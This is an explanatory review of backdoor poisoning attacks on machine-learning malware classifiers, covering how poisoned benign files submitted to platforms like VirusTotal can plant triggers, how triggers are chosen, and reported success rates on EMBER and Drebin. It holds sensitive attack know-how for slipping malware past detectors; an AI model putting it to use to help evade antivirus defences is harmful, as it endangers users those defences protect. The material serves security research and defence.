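# Backdoor poisoning of malware classifiers: results on feature vectors and results on real programs

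## Malware classifiers, poisoned training data and backdoors

A malware classifier is a program that labels files as malicious or benign. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are rules that analysts write by hand to recognise one family of malware. Signatures rarely catch new malware. A classifier built with machine learning derives its rules from labelled examples, which helps it detect new malware but also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the examples. An attacker who can add files to the training set may be able to make the classifier label any program containing a certain pattern as benign. Security researchers call this a backdoor. They have created many in experiments, but they disagree about how much danger backdoors pose to products in use.

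### From a file to a verdict

Most of the classifiers in these experiments use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The alternative, dynamic analysis, runs the file in a virtual machine and records what happens. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual reasons for avoiding dynamic analysis: it needs a lot of computing, and some malware can detect the virtual machine and change its behaviour.

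A static classifier normally first converts a file into a feature vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The standard example for Windows executables is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public dataset with code that converts each file into 2,351 numbers. The code parses the file's headers for items such as its size, its timestamp and the type of machine it targets. It also lists the file's sections and the outside functions that the program imports, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and gathers statistics on readable text, such as the number of strings that look like web addresses. Because programs can import any number of functions but the vector has a fixed length, *EMBER* uses feature hashing, in which a mathematical function assigns each imported function's name to one of 1,024 slots. Unrelated names may end up sharing a slot.

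Anderson and Roth trained a model on these vectors and their labels using LightGBM, a tool that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. With 100 trees and default settings, the model detected about 93% of the malware in the test set and falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign files.

Android apps get similar treatment in a system by Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*. It collects strings from an app's code and from its manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs: the permissions it requests, the sensitive system functions it calls, the network addresses it contains. The researchers found roughly 545,000 different strings across their collection, and the vector has one position for each, holding 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. The classifier is a weighted sum,

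$$f(x)=\sum_{s \in x} w_s,$$

where $s$ runs over the strings in app $x$ and $w_s$ is the weight that training gave to each. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the system flags the app. Permission to send text messages, for instance, carried a positive weight, since a good deal of Android malware at the time ran up charges on premium numbers. The system caught 94% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

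A raw-byte detector works on the bytes of a file instead of a list of features. MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues built, takes in up to about two million bytes in order. It turns each byte value into a short learned vector, runs 128 filters over stretches of 500 bytes, keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and classifies the file from those responses. Nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter or write a parser, which would depend on file-format rules that malware often breaks. When Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind EMBER, it did slightly worse than their feature-based model, detecting 92.2% of malware at the same false-alarm rate.

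*Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, October 2026) describes a newer raw-byte detector that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It classified about 98% of its test files correctly from the first 50,000 bytes of each. The files came from a different collection, so the figure does not settle which approach is better. For backdoors, the important difference between the approaches is their input. A raw-byte detector receives the file itself, whereas a feature-based classifier receives a summary that an experimenter can edit without changing any program.

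### Where the training files come from

Commercial classifiers need far more examples than any company can collect and check alone. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that training takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. They describe benign software as especially difficult to cover because it comes in so many versions and includes so many programs written for one customer. Companies therefore acquire files from outside platforms, add a smaller set they have vetted themselves, compute the features, train the model and send it to users' machines.

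VirusTotal is the platform mentioned most often in this research. Anyone can upload a file to it. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, more than 70 antivirus scanners examine the file, the scanner companies receive the results, and paying customers may also receive the file. VirusTotal says that when the site began, users got a free report and antivirus companies got new samples in return. A speaker at the security conference CAMLIS called such feeds "an ideal vector for poisoning attacks" in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019).

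The scanners also supply the labels, and each dataset has its own rule for combining their results. Anderson and Roth labeled a file benign if no scanner flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. Arp and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least two of ten scanners flagged it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the successor to EMBER, required detections from at least five scanners with no known business ties. It labeled a file benign only if every scanner still found it clean at least 30 days after its first submission, and it excluded files that met neither condition.

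Vendors also retrain their models on fresh files, because malware changes and a model trained on old files gets worse at recognising new ones, an effect known as concept drift. The baseline model of Joyce and colleagues held up well over the twelve weeks after its training data ended but did noticeably worse on malware families that were absent from that data. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, treat this retraining as an opportunity for the attacker, since every round can take in files from outside.

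An attacker who uses this route can choose which files to submit, but the scanners assign the labels. Severi and colleagues conclude that a clean-label attack is "a de-facto necessity". The poisoned files must be benign programs that the scanners still label benign after the attacker adds the pattern. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker could add the pattern to malware and label it benign.

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain why researchers generally expect the clean-label version to be harder. The contents of a benign example already fit its label, so the model has less reason to lean on the added pattern. The same property makes the poison harder to spot, since an inspector who opens one of the files finds nothing mislabelled. (Whether submitted files would reach a vendor's training set at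 all is a separate dispute.)

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Poisoning is any attempt to influence a model by inserting or altering training examples. Some poisoning aims to make a model worse at everything, and some aims to get a single chosen file misclassified. A backdoor attack aims to get malware misclassified only when it contains a particular pattern, which the attacker can reuse in many files. This pattern is called the trigger or, in some papers, the watermark. The attacker adds the trigger to a number of benign programs and submits them. A company trains its model on these programs, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the benign label. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware so that the model labels it benign. For a feature-based classifier, the trigger is a handful of features with set values, such as feature 12 equal to 7 and feature 300 equal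 to 0.

Severi and colleagues write the goal as three conditions. Let $F$ be the model trained on clean data and $F_b$ the model trained on poisoned data, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. For ordinary files $X$ and for malware $X_b$ that carries the trigger, the attacker wants

$$F_b(X)=F(X), \qquad F(X_b)=1, \qquad F_b(X_b)=0.$$

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because the company's routine tests on ordinary files give the same results as before. The other two require that the trigger work on the poisoned model and fail on the clean one. In Drebin, which scores an app with a weighted sum, the attacker wants training to give a few strings weights so negative that they cancel the weights of everything malicious in the app, while apps without those strings score much as before.

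The condition on the clean model also separates a backdoor from evasion. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters a malicious file until the trained model classifies it as benign. The two attacks can look identical in use, since in both a modified piece of malware gets through. But if the modification would also have fooled a clean model, the poisoning contributed nothing. Severi and colleagues note that a backdoor takes more computation at the start but can then be used with many different pieces of malware.

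### How experiments report success

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplies. If 6,000 files out of 600,000 are poisoned, the rate is 1%. Some papers divide by the number of benign files alone, so if 300,000 of the files are benign, the same attack has a rate of 2%.

Two common measures of a backdoor's success are accuracy on triggered malware, which falls as the attack gets stronger, and attack success rate, which rises. Suppose an experimenter adds a trigger to 250 malicious files and the clean model detects 200 of them. The other 50 are excluded because they would have evaded detection without the backdoor. If the backdoored model detects 30 of the 200 and classifies 170 as benign, its accuracy on triggered malware is 15% and the attack success rate is 85%. If a stronger attack left only 10 detected, the figures would be 5% and 95%.

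Severi and colleagues use the first measure, which starts at 100% and falls as the attack gets stronger. Utomo and colleagues use the second. However, Northeastern University's lecture slides on the experiments of Severi and colleagues, *Poisoning static malware classification*, give some of the results as success rates. The two figures add up to 100% only when both are calculated over the same files. Dividing the 170 by all 250 triggered files would give 68% for the same attack.

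Experimenters also report accuracy on clean files and the rate of false alarms. A large change in either would reveal the attack. False alarms matter more, because they cost a security company money and a sudden rise would prompt someone to look at the training data.

### The datasets

Five collections supply the data for many of the experiments: EMBER, its successor, Drebin, AndroZoo and a set of files from the malware blog Contagio. AndroZoo is a growing archive of Android apps with antivirus results attached. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues, in *AndroZoo*, say it was released in 2016 and believe it is the largest such archive open to researchers. Contagio (2013) posted its clean and malicious files for testing and research, and Severi and colleagues took their PDF documents from them.

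| Dataset | File types | Size | Features per file | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, first version | Windows | 600,000 labelled training files, 200,000 test files | 2,351 | to December 2017 | Anderson and Roth |
| EMBER2024 | Windows, Android, Linux, PDF | 3.2 million files | 2,568 | September 2023 to December 2024 | Joyce and colleagues |
| Drebin | Android | 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps | about 545,000 | August 2010 to October 2012 | Arp and colleagues |
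| AndroZoo | Android | 27.4 million apps | whole apps, no set vector | 2016 onwards | AndroZoo |
| Contagio | PDF in these experiments | 16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious files | 135 in the PDF experiments | posted March 2013 | Contagio, Northeastern University |

EMBER contains features extracted from programs but not the programs, because copyright prevents Anderson and Roth from sharing the benign ones. They also released a hash of each file, which researchers with access to VirusTotal can use to look for the original. EMBER2024 has the same restriction, though Joyce and colleagues supply code for downloading the files. Researchers who have only the dataset can easily edit a feature vector but cannot edit the program, which probably explains much of the preference for experiments on vectors. AndroZoo holds actual apps, so researchers who want to alter working Android software can start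 there.

The datasets also vary in age and difficulty. Anderson and Roth called their own dataset, EMBER, "relatively 'easy'" because more than 40 scanners had already detected each malicious file in it. EMBER2024 adds a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that no scanner detected at first. PdfRep's creators, who published a later collection of PDF files on IEEE DataPort, say the existing PDF datasets, including Contagio, are not representative.

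### Three views of the danger

Researchers call the set of possible feature vectors the feature space and the set of real files the problem space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalized this distinction for evasion attacks. One view of backdoor poisoning is that experiments that edit vectors already measure the threat, because they show what a classifier will learn from poisoned data. Another is that the proper test is a file that still works with a trigger built in, and that the threat is real because researchers have made such files. A third is that the attacker in most of these experiments knows more about the model, or has more influence over its training data, than a real attacker could.

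Most authors hold some mixture of the three, and their disagreement shows mainly in what their experiments assume. Severi and colleagues begin with an attacker who may change any feature, then move to one who must produce a working file. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a backdoor designed to protect only one author's malware, has versions for feature vectors and for programs. Utomo and colleagues edit only feature vectors, but on the 2018 edition of EMBER they limit themselves to 17 of its 2,381 features, a restriction taken from earlier work on real executables. They state that they did not check their triggers in any actual program.

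## Why changing a feature vector is not the same as changing a program

An experimenter can raise one number in an EMBER vector and leave the other 2,350 unchanged. A programmer editing the executable behind that vector can rarely do the same, because a single edit tends to change several numbers at once and some combinations of numbers cannot occur in any file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, works out the consequences for evasion attacks, and parts of its account need changes before they apply to backdoors. According to the paper, more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared in the previous six years. About 40 of those dealt with malware, and many of the 40 worked only with feature vectors.

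### From file to vector and back

The account starts with a feature mapping, a function $\varphi$ that takes a file $z$ in the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ and returns a vector $x$ in the feature space $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X}, \qquad \varphi(z)=x.$$

The code that comes with EMBER converts a file into a feature vector, and running it is easy. An attacker who has found an effective vector has to do the reverse and find a file that produces it. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

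For software, the mapping $\varphi$ usually has no inverse because it is neither injective nor surjective. Many files can share a vector. Two Android apps with the same permissions, system calls and network addresses can get the same Drebin vector even if one sorts photographs and the other sorts invoices. Other vectors correspond to no file. For example, a program with three sections cannot have five writable ones, but an experimenter can still enter those numbers in a vector.

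An attacker can work around the lack of an inverse if the feature computation is differentiable. Nobody can recover a unique picture from the features an image classifier's neural network computes, but an attacker can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would move the output and adjust the pixels accordingly. Code that parses a header or counts imported functions is not differentiable, so the attacker has to try edits and check the resulting vectors, or use edits whose effects they have already measured.

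### What counts as a valid file

An attacker applies a sequence of edits, $\mathbf{T}$, to a file $z$ to produce $\mathbf{T}(z)$. Pierazzi and colleagues place a set of four constraints, $\Gamma$, on the result.

One constraint is the set of available transformations, the edits that the attacker can make automatically. In their own Android experiments, the researchers only added code to malware, to keep its malicious functions intact.

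The edits must also preserve semantics: the altered program has to do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on testing. The two programs count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test $\tau$ in a chosen suite,

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau}=[\![\mathbf{T}(z)]\!]^{\tau}.$$

A claim that an altered program still works is therefore only as good as the tests behind it.

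Plausibility means that an analyst who opens the file would take it for an ordinary program. This is hard to check automatically, so some researchers have asked software developers whether altered source code looks natural.

The remaining constraint is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may clean up a file before computing its features, for instance by deleting code that can never run. The attack needs the clean-up step $\mathbf{A}$ to leave the modified program unchanged, so $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z))=\mathbf{T}(z)$. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* faults an earlier attack, which added single lines to an Android app's manifest, for failing to meet this constraint. The added lines don't harm the app, but a defender can find and remove permissions that the code never uses. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended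 Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) lists "absent artifacts" in place of this constraint, a name that emphasizes the traces an edit leaves in the file.

Some of these requirements translate into limits on the vector, such as a count that may rise but not fall. Pierazzi and colleagues call these limits $\Omega$. They are looser than $\Gamma$, because no limit on a list of numbers can express the requirement that a program runs. Keeping every edited vector within $\Omega$ therefore meets only some of the requirements for a real file.

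### Side-effect features

A small invented example shows what happens in between. Suppose a classifier describes each program by five numbers: its size in kilobytes, its number of sections, how many of those sections are writable (the program may change their contents while it runs), its number of imported functions and its number of web addresses. One program has the vector

$$x=(120,\;4,\;1,\;30,\;2).$$

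An attacker's algorithm recommends five writable sections and no other change. The wanted change is $\delta=(0,0,4,0,0)$ and the wanted vector is $(120,4,5,30,2)$. No file has that vector, since a program with four sections cannot have five writable ones. If the attacker can only add sections, and each takes up one kilobyte, then four new writable sections give

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))=(124,\;8,\;5,\;30,\;2)=x+\delta+\eta, \qquad \eta=(4,\;4,\;0,\;0,\;0).$$

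The vector $\eta$ holds the side-effect features, which change only because the file must stay valid. They depend on which changes the attacker can make. An attacker who could also make the existing sections writable would need only one new section, reducing $\eta$ to $(1,1,0,0,0)$, although a writable code section might make an analyst suspicious.

An edit's side effects also depend on the program being edited. Inserting Android code that needs internet access also adds the internet permission, unless the app already has it. For this reason, Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate an edit's effect on the classifier in advance.

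That effect can help or hinder the attack. If benign programs tend to have more sections than malware, the extra sections in the example push the score further towards benign. If malware has more, they push it back towards malware. The researchers compare the step from $x+\delta$ to $x+\delta+\eta$ to projection in numerical optimisation, which moves a solution from outside the permitted region to a point inside it. If the attacker starts from the best vector that $\Omega$ allows, this step can only reduce the confidence of the attack or leave it unchanged, but it may increase the confidence if the starting vector is mediocre. So a trigger in a real file need not be weaker than the trigger an experimenter tried on vectors, unless the experimenter had found the strongest one.

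Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks from different fields and found that only some had side effects. The attacks on images, audio and text had none, and neither did an attack that appends bytes to Windows programs to fool MalConv. Attacks on PDF files and on software that identifies a program's author had almost none, while attacks on JavaScript and Android classifiers did have them. The gap between vectors and files therefore varies with the type of file, the features and the edit.

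### When success on vectors implies success on files

Pierazzi and colleagues prove one condition that every problem-space attack must meet and another that guarantees one. Both use a function that compares the classifier's scores. With only two classes it is

$$f(x)=h_{\text{malicious}}(x)-h_{\text{benign}}(x),$$

where each $h$ measures how well $x$ fits a class. The classifier calls a file benign when $f$ is negative.

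The necessary condition is that a permitted change to the vector fools the classifier:

$$\exists\,\delta^{*}\models\Omega:\quad f(x+\delta^{*})<0.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The proof subtracts the original vector from the vector of any valid altered file that fools the classifier. The difference is a change that fools the classifier and satisfies $\Omega$, because the file satisfies the stricter $\Gamma$. So if no such change exists, no such file can exist.

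Experiments on vectors can rule attacks out, but only if the search was thorough and the constraints $\Omega$ were no tighter than real files require. A successful attack on vectors is less informative, because there may be no real file with that vector.

The sufficient condition adds a demand on the attacker's edits:

$$\forall\,\delta\models\Omega,\;\exists\,\mathbf{T}:\quad \mathbf{T}(z)\models\Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))=x+\delta.$$

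The condition is that for every permitted change to the vector, some valid edit produces exactly that change and no others. An attacker who can set each feature separately meets this condition by making the changes one after another. Images come close to meeting it because anyone can alter one pixel without changing its neighbours.

An attacker needs only one effective feature vector and one file that matches it. Pierazzi and colleagues require an edit for every permitted change because the attacker may not know which edit works. As a result, most malware meets only one of the two conditions: an effective vector exists, but the attacker cannot set every feature at will. The theorems do not establish whether an attack would work in those cases, and the only way to find out is to build the file.

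A corollary partly solves this problem. If exact edits exist for some of the features, the attacker can search among those alone. Severi and colleagues did this when they cut EMBER down to 17 features for their Windows experiments.

### Three reasons why vectors and files come apart

#### Hashed features

EMBER hashes the names of imported functions, so one cannot tell from the number in a slot which functions produced it. Severi and colleagues argue that hash functions are hard to run backwards, which makes it extremely difficult to set a hashed feature to a chosen value by editing a program. They discarded all hashed features and kept 35 features that they could edit directly. They also left out EMBER's 256 byte counts, which are not hashed but are hard to control because almost anything added to a file changes them. Files with the wanted values for the excluded features may exist, but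 the researchers had no practical way to produce them.

#### Features that depend on one another

The sections in the invented example come from a real case. Severi and colleagues found that EMBER's count of writable sections and its count of all sections could require conflicting changes to a file. To avoid a complicated system of constraints, they dropped from the trigger any feature that more than one other feature affects, such as the total number of sections. But leaving the total out of the trigger does not stop it from rising with each added section, and the classifier still uses it.

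Another option is to write down the dependencies. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) describes a language for stating linear and non-linear relationships between features, along with attack algorithms that satisfy them. For the invented classifier, one rule would be that the third number may not exceed the second. Such rules let an experimenter keep working with vectors while avoiding many impossible ones. But they cover only the relationships someone has listed, and they cannot show that a program runs.

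Severi and colleagues also tried a strategy that needs no list. It selects feature values one at a time and, after each choice, keeps only the benign files that have all the values chosen so far. The finished trigger is therefore a combination that occurs in real software. This shows that the values are compatible with one another, provided they do not depend on features outside the trigger, but it does not show that a particular piece of malware can be modified to have them.

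#### Changes that can only add

Deleting part of a program is likely to break it, so most methods only add material. This means the attacker cannot use a trigger that requires a smaller file or fewer web addresses than the program already has. Severi and colleagues suggest that the attacker either skip the files that a trigger does not fit, or search only for triggers that fit nearly every file and accept a weaker effect. They did the first on Windows, where they had plenty of files, and the second on Android.

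With Drebin's zeros and ones, adding material can only turn a 0 into a 1. Yang, Chen and colleagues built this into the trigger in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. They write it as a mask $m$, with a 1 for each feature in the trigger, and compute the poisoned vector as

$$x^{*}=(1-m)\odot x+m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Features in the mask become 1 and the rest keep their values. The absence of a string can never be part of such a trigger.

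The number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because one inserted piece of code can bring many features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both Drebin and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Fooling the hardened version took more features, but the altered apps differed little in size and complexity from the ones that fooled ordinary Drebin. A trigger of 20 features may therefore take less work to add to a program than a trigger of five, if the 20 tend to occur together in real code.

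### What a backdoor adds

A backdoor attacker has to fit the same trigger into many benign files and into the malware. If the trigger consists of a set of features $S$ with values $v_i$, every file $z$ that carries it has to satisfy

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}_z(z))_i=v_i \quad \text{for all } i\in S.$$

The edit $\mathbf{T}_z$ has a subscript because each program starts from different values and needs different changes. Suppose the trigger in the five-feature example is "eight sections, five of them writable" and the attacker can only add sections.

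| Program | Sections | Writable sections | What the trigger requires | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | four new sections, all writable | yes |
| B | 6 | 4 | two new sections, one writable | yes |
| C | 4 | 0 | five new writable sections, with room for only four | no |
| D | 9 | 3 | fewer sections than the program has | no |

If C and D are benign programs, the attacker can ignore them and poison others. If C is the malware that the attacker wants to protect, the trigger is useless and the attacker has to search for another one. Benign programs are interchangeable, so needing a trigger that fits many of them is a mild restriction, but needing one that fits many malicious programs can be a severe restriction. It is most severe for a backdoor meant to hide any malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* protects a single author's malware, so its trigger has to fit fewer malicious programs.

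In evasion, side effects act on a model that does not change, but in a backdoor attack they are also present in the poisoned training files, so the model learns from them. Yang and colleagues therefore write the final trigger as $m+\eta$, the wanted features plus the side effects. To keep $\eta$ small, they choose, for each wanted feature, the piece of code that adds the fewest other features. A side effect that appears in every poisoned file and again in the malware becomes part of the trigger, while one that varies from file to file is noise. Features that record only presence or absence are less prone to this variation. For example, an edit that adds the internet permission leaves it present in every app, whether or not the app had it before, whereas file sizes and counts end up at different values in different programs.

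#### The constraints for hosts and for malware

The framework for evasion has no condition on labels, because an evasive file does not have to pass through anyone's training set. A clean-label backdoor does need one. Writing $L$ for the label that the scanners assign, the attacker needs

$$L(\mathbf{T}_z(z))=\text{benign}$$

for each poisoned program. The scanners examine the file, whereas the classifier receives only the vector, and two files with the same vector can get different labels. No experiment on vectors can test this condition. Yang and colleagues took precautions by using only code from benign apps, so as not to change a label by accident.

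Preserving a program's semantics matters most for the malware, which is useless to the attacker if it stops working. Severi and colleagues require only that the benign programs keep their benign label. In principle, a broken program that scanners still label benign would poison the model just as well.

Plausibility is harder to define for poisoning, because Pierazzi and colleagues apply its tests to one file at a time, while a company that trains on submitted files has all the poisoned ones together. Each file may look ordinary even though thousands of them share the same unusual values. The trigger also has to survive preprocessing in both the training files and the malware. If preprocessing removes it from the training files, the model never learns it, and if preprocessing removes it from the malware, the backdoor stays inactive.

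#### Whether the theorems carry over

Any backdoor attack that works on real files has an equivalent that works on feature vectors. A feature-based model learns only from vectors, so if a set of files gives it a backdoor, training it on the vectors of those files with the same labels would produce the same backdoor. However, those vectors may contain side effects that differ from file to file, while most experiments paste one fixed pattern into every vector. If the fixed pattern fails, a less uniform attack might still succeed.

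For backdoors, the sufficient condition has three parts, and if all three hold, any backdoor that works on vectors also works on files. First, exact edits must exist for the malware and for every benign program the attacker uses. Second, the benign programs must keep their labels, which exact edits do not guarantee. Third, the edited files must reach the training set. The corollary about editable features is also narrower, because the attacker can use only features that are editable in both the benign programs and the malware.

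### Poisoning before backdoors

Researchers studied attackers who supply training data to security software well before anyone put a backdoor in a malware classifier. In 2006, two groups attacked Polygraph, a system that examined suspicious network traffic and automatically wrote signatures for worms, programs that spread between machines by themselves. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006), a simulated worm sent a fake message along with each copy of itself. The fake shared some random bytes with that copy but lacked the bytes that the worm needed to break into a machine. Polygraph grouped similar messages, so it paired each copy with its own fake and built signatures from the shared random bytes, which later copies did not contain. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate at least 80% irrelevant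 traffic, but 50% was enough to prevent reliable signatures when that traffic was added deliberately.

This attack depends on harmless messages getting into the pool of worm samples. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out that a more accurate initial detector would keep those messages out, and they designed attacks in which every training sample is correctly labeled. In one, early copies of the worm carry meaningless byte strings. Polygraph treats the strings as essential parts of the worm and includes them in its signature, and later copies leave them out to evade it. By the researchers' analysis, a worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33%.

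Because it uses correct labels, this attack is an early relative of clean-label poisoning. Newsome and colleagues planted a pattern in malicious samples so that the worm would go undetected when the pattern was later absent, whereas a backdoor attacker plants a pattern in benign samples so that malware containing it will be missed. The inverse feature-mapping problem hardly arose in the 2006 attack, because Polygraph's features were strings of bytes that an attacker could add directly to a message.

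*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), by Biggio and colleagues, showed that a very small share of specially designed samples could seriously disrupt the groupings produced by Malheur, an open-source tool that sorts malware into families by its behaviour. The attack damaged the results in general and had no trigger. When Severi and colleagues published their experiments in 2020, they wrote that nobody had yet investigated whether backdoors would work on malware classifiers.

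## The view that feature-space experiments measure the threat

Because a feature-based classifier learns only from vectors, a researcher can test its response to poisoned data by editing vectors, retraining the model and counting how much triggered malware it misses. Few researchers who work this way claim that an attacker could produce every vector they try. *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes an Android malware detector designed for a robustness competition, states a typical position in a footnote: attacks on vectors help in studying a model's theoretical limits, but a vector that evades the model does not guarantee that a working app exists. The competition's benchmark accordingly tests vectors and real apps on separate tracks.

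### The case for working with vectors

Severi and colleagues describe their unrestricted experiments as a study of "worst-case conditions from the defender's point of view". If a thorough search finds no trigger that works for an attacker who can edit any feature, a more limited attacker should fail too.

Lists of editable features also go out of date. The 17 features Severi and colleagues kept for Windows are the ones their own tool could set. They expect that better methods of turning vectors into files will make attacks like theirs much more effective, and they note that an advanced attacker could write new software to suit a trigger. A defender who tests only against the current list may have to test again when someone publishes a better tool.

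A more practical reason to use feature vectors is speed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed several evasion attacks. Producing one altered vector for a piece of Windows malware took 0.002 seconds on average. An attack that altered the file itself and ran it to check that it still worked took 45 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long. At that pace, 6,000 files would take about three days. Poisoning does not require a separate search for every file, so its gap is probably smaller, but vectors are still far more convenient for comparing dozens of attacks and repeating each one.

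Feature vectors also let an experimenter change one thing at a time. Utomo and colleagues tested how much a trigger's effect depends on its values rather than on the choice of features. They kept the features and the type of classifier fixed and compared eight ways of choosing values, on two datasets, with two ways of choosing which benign files to poison and three runs of each, for a total of 96 poisoned models. With real programs, each new value would have brought its own side effects, and the comparison would have mixed these with the effect of the value itself.

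Finally, experimenters can narrow the gap by editing only features that someone has already changed in real files. The main dispute is over how well this works, which depends on what the restriction leaves out.

### What an unrestricted attacker achieved on EMBER

Severi and colleagues chose their trigger features with SHAP, a method that divides a model's verdict on a file among the file's features. It borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. If the model gives file $x$ a probability $p(x)$ of being malicious, then

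$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\phi_0+\sum_j \phi_j(x),$$

where $\phi_0$ is a baseline and $\phi_j(x)$ is the contribution of feature $j$. Positive contributions push the verdict towards malicious and negative ones push it towards benign. For an invented classifier with three features and a baseline of 0, contributions of 1.5, −0.4 and −0.3 add up to 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

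Adding up a feature's contributions over the whole training set measures its general importance, but positive and negative contributions can cancel out. If a feature contributes +1 in 500 files and −1 in another 500, its signed total is zero, while the total of the absolute values is 1,000. This feature has a lot of influence without favouring either class. The researchers used absolute totals to find influential features and signed totals to find features that lean towards benign.

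These scores supported two strategies. One places the trigger where the model has little evidence either way, so a modest number of poisoned files can outweigh that evidence. The other imitates patterns the model already associates with benign software. Neither strategy depends on the inner workings of a particular type of model, so the same approach could be used on both decision trees and neural networks.

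Against the LightGBM tree model, the most effective strategy used a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. With 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, it reduced average accuracy on triggered malware to below 3%. With 1,500 poisoned files, the model still did worse than random guessing. Its accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average, and false alarms rose by less than one per thousand benign files, so routine testing would probably have missed the attack.

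The neural network was more resistant to the attack. At the same poisoning rate, the best strategy reduced its accuracy to 5.05% with a 32-feature trigger and 0.75% with a 128-feature one. Trigger size mattered more than the number of poisoned files.

Both results are strong evidence about what the models can learn, but weaker evidence that an attacker could put these triggers in real files. Severi and colleagues could edit only 35 EMBER features directly, so a trigger of 128 features must include many that they had no practical way to set. For the eight-feature trigger behind the 3% figure, each value was chosen separately, and Severi and colleagues found that triggers chosen this way match no existing program after three or four features. Someone might still be able to build a program with all eight values, but the experiment provides no evidence of that.

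Their greedy strategy, which keeps only values that occur together in real benign programs, avoids this objection. Even at 32 features, hundreds or thousands of benign files already matched its triggers. It was less effective against the tree model but worked very well against the neural network. A clean neural network often misclassified benign programs as malicious once they carried one of the separately chosen triggers, whereas the greedy triggers changed its accuracy on them by only about 0.3%. This matters for clean-label attacks because scanners, though they are different programs, may also flag a poisoned file that one clean detector classifies as malicious. The attack was weaker but still effective when the researchers restricted it to the 17 editable features.

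### Near-zero accuracy from thirty files

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, needed far fewer poisoned files. According to their abstract, poisoning 0.01% of the "class set" reduced accuracy on triggered malware to nearly 0%. The class is benign software, so on EMBER this is 30 of the 300,000 benign training files, or 0.005% of the labelled training set. With those 30 files, a neural network detected 0.22% of triggered malware when the trigger had four features and 0.013% when it had 16. In a separate experiment, a single poisoned file reduced accuracy to zero.

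The proposed explanation is sparsity. Many EMBER features can take a huge range of values, but nearly all programs fall within a small part of it. For example, most programs have a few writable sections and a small number have a great many. If the trigger lies in an almost empty part of the range, the model can classify everything there as benign without making mistakes on ordinary files. The choice of benign programs also matters. The usual features are enough to classify a program that resembles most other benign software, so the model relies on the trigger only for untypical ones.

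To separate the effects of trigger and file, Tian and colleagues tested each kind of trigger with each way of choosing files. One comparison used 30 poisoned files and a 16-feature trigger of the kind that had worked best against Severi and colleagues' tree model. The neural network still detected 48% of triggered malware when the poisoned files were benign files close to the target malware, but 6% when they were atypical benign files. Tian and colleagues also found that adding more typical benign files to the poison could weaken an attack, although earlier work had assumed that more poison always helps. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

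Severi and colleagues also ran controls in which they added triggers to malware without poisoning anything. A greedy trigger of 16 features reduced the clean neural network's detection rate to 19%, so much of the trigger's apparent success as a backdoor was evasion. The EMBER network detected all the malware carrying the separately chosen triggers until it was poisoned. This supports Severi and colleagues' reading of their results, since the strategy behind their 3% figure is one of those that had no effect without poisoning, though the control used a neural network and the 3% figure comes from a tree model.

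Tian and colleagues also state in the abstract that they consider problem-space constraints. In the classifier experiments, they did this mostly by shortening the list of features. For Windows, they removed hashed features and features that strongly affect others, which left 16. For Android, they limited the trigger to 16 entries from one category, the components that an app declares. They also assumed that the attacker had no access to the victim's training data and had to make the poison from a separate set of files.

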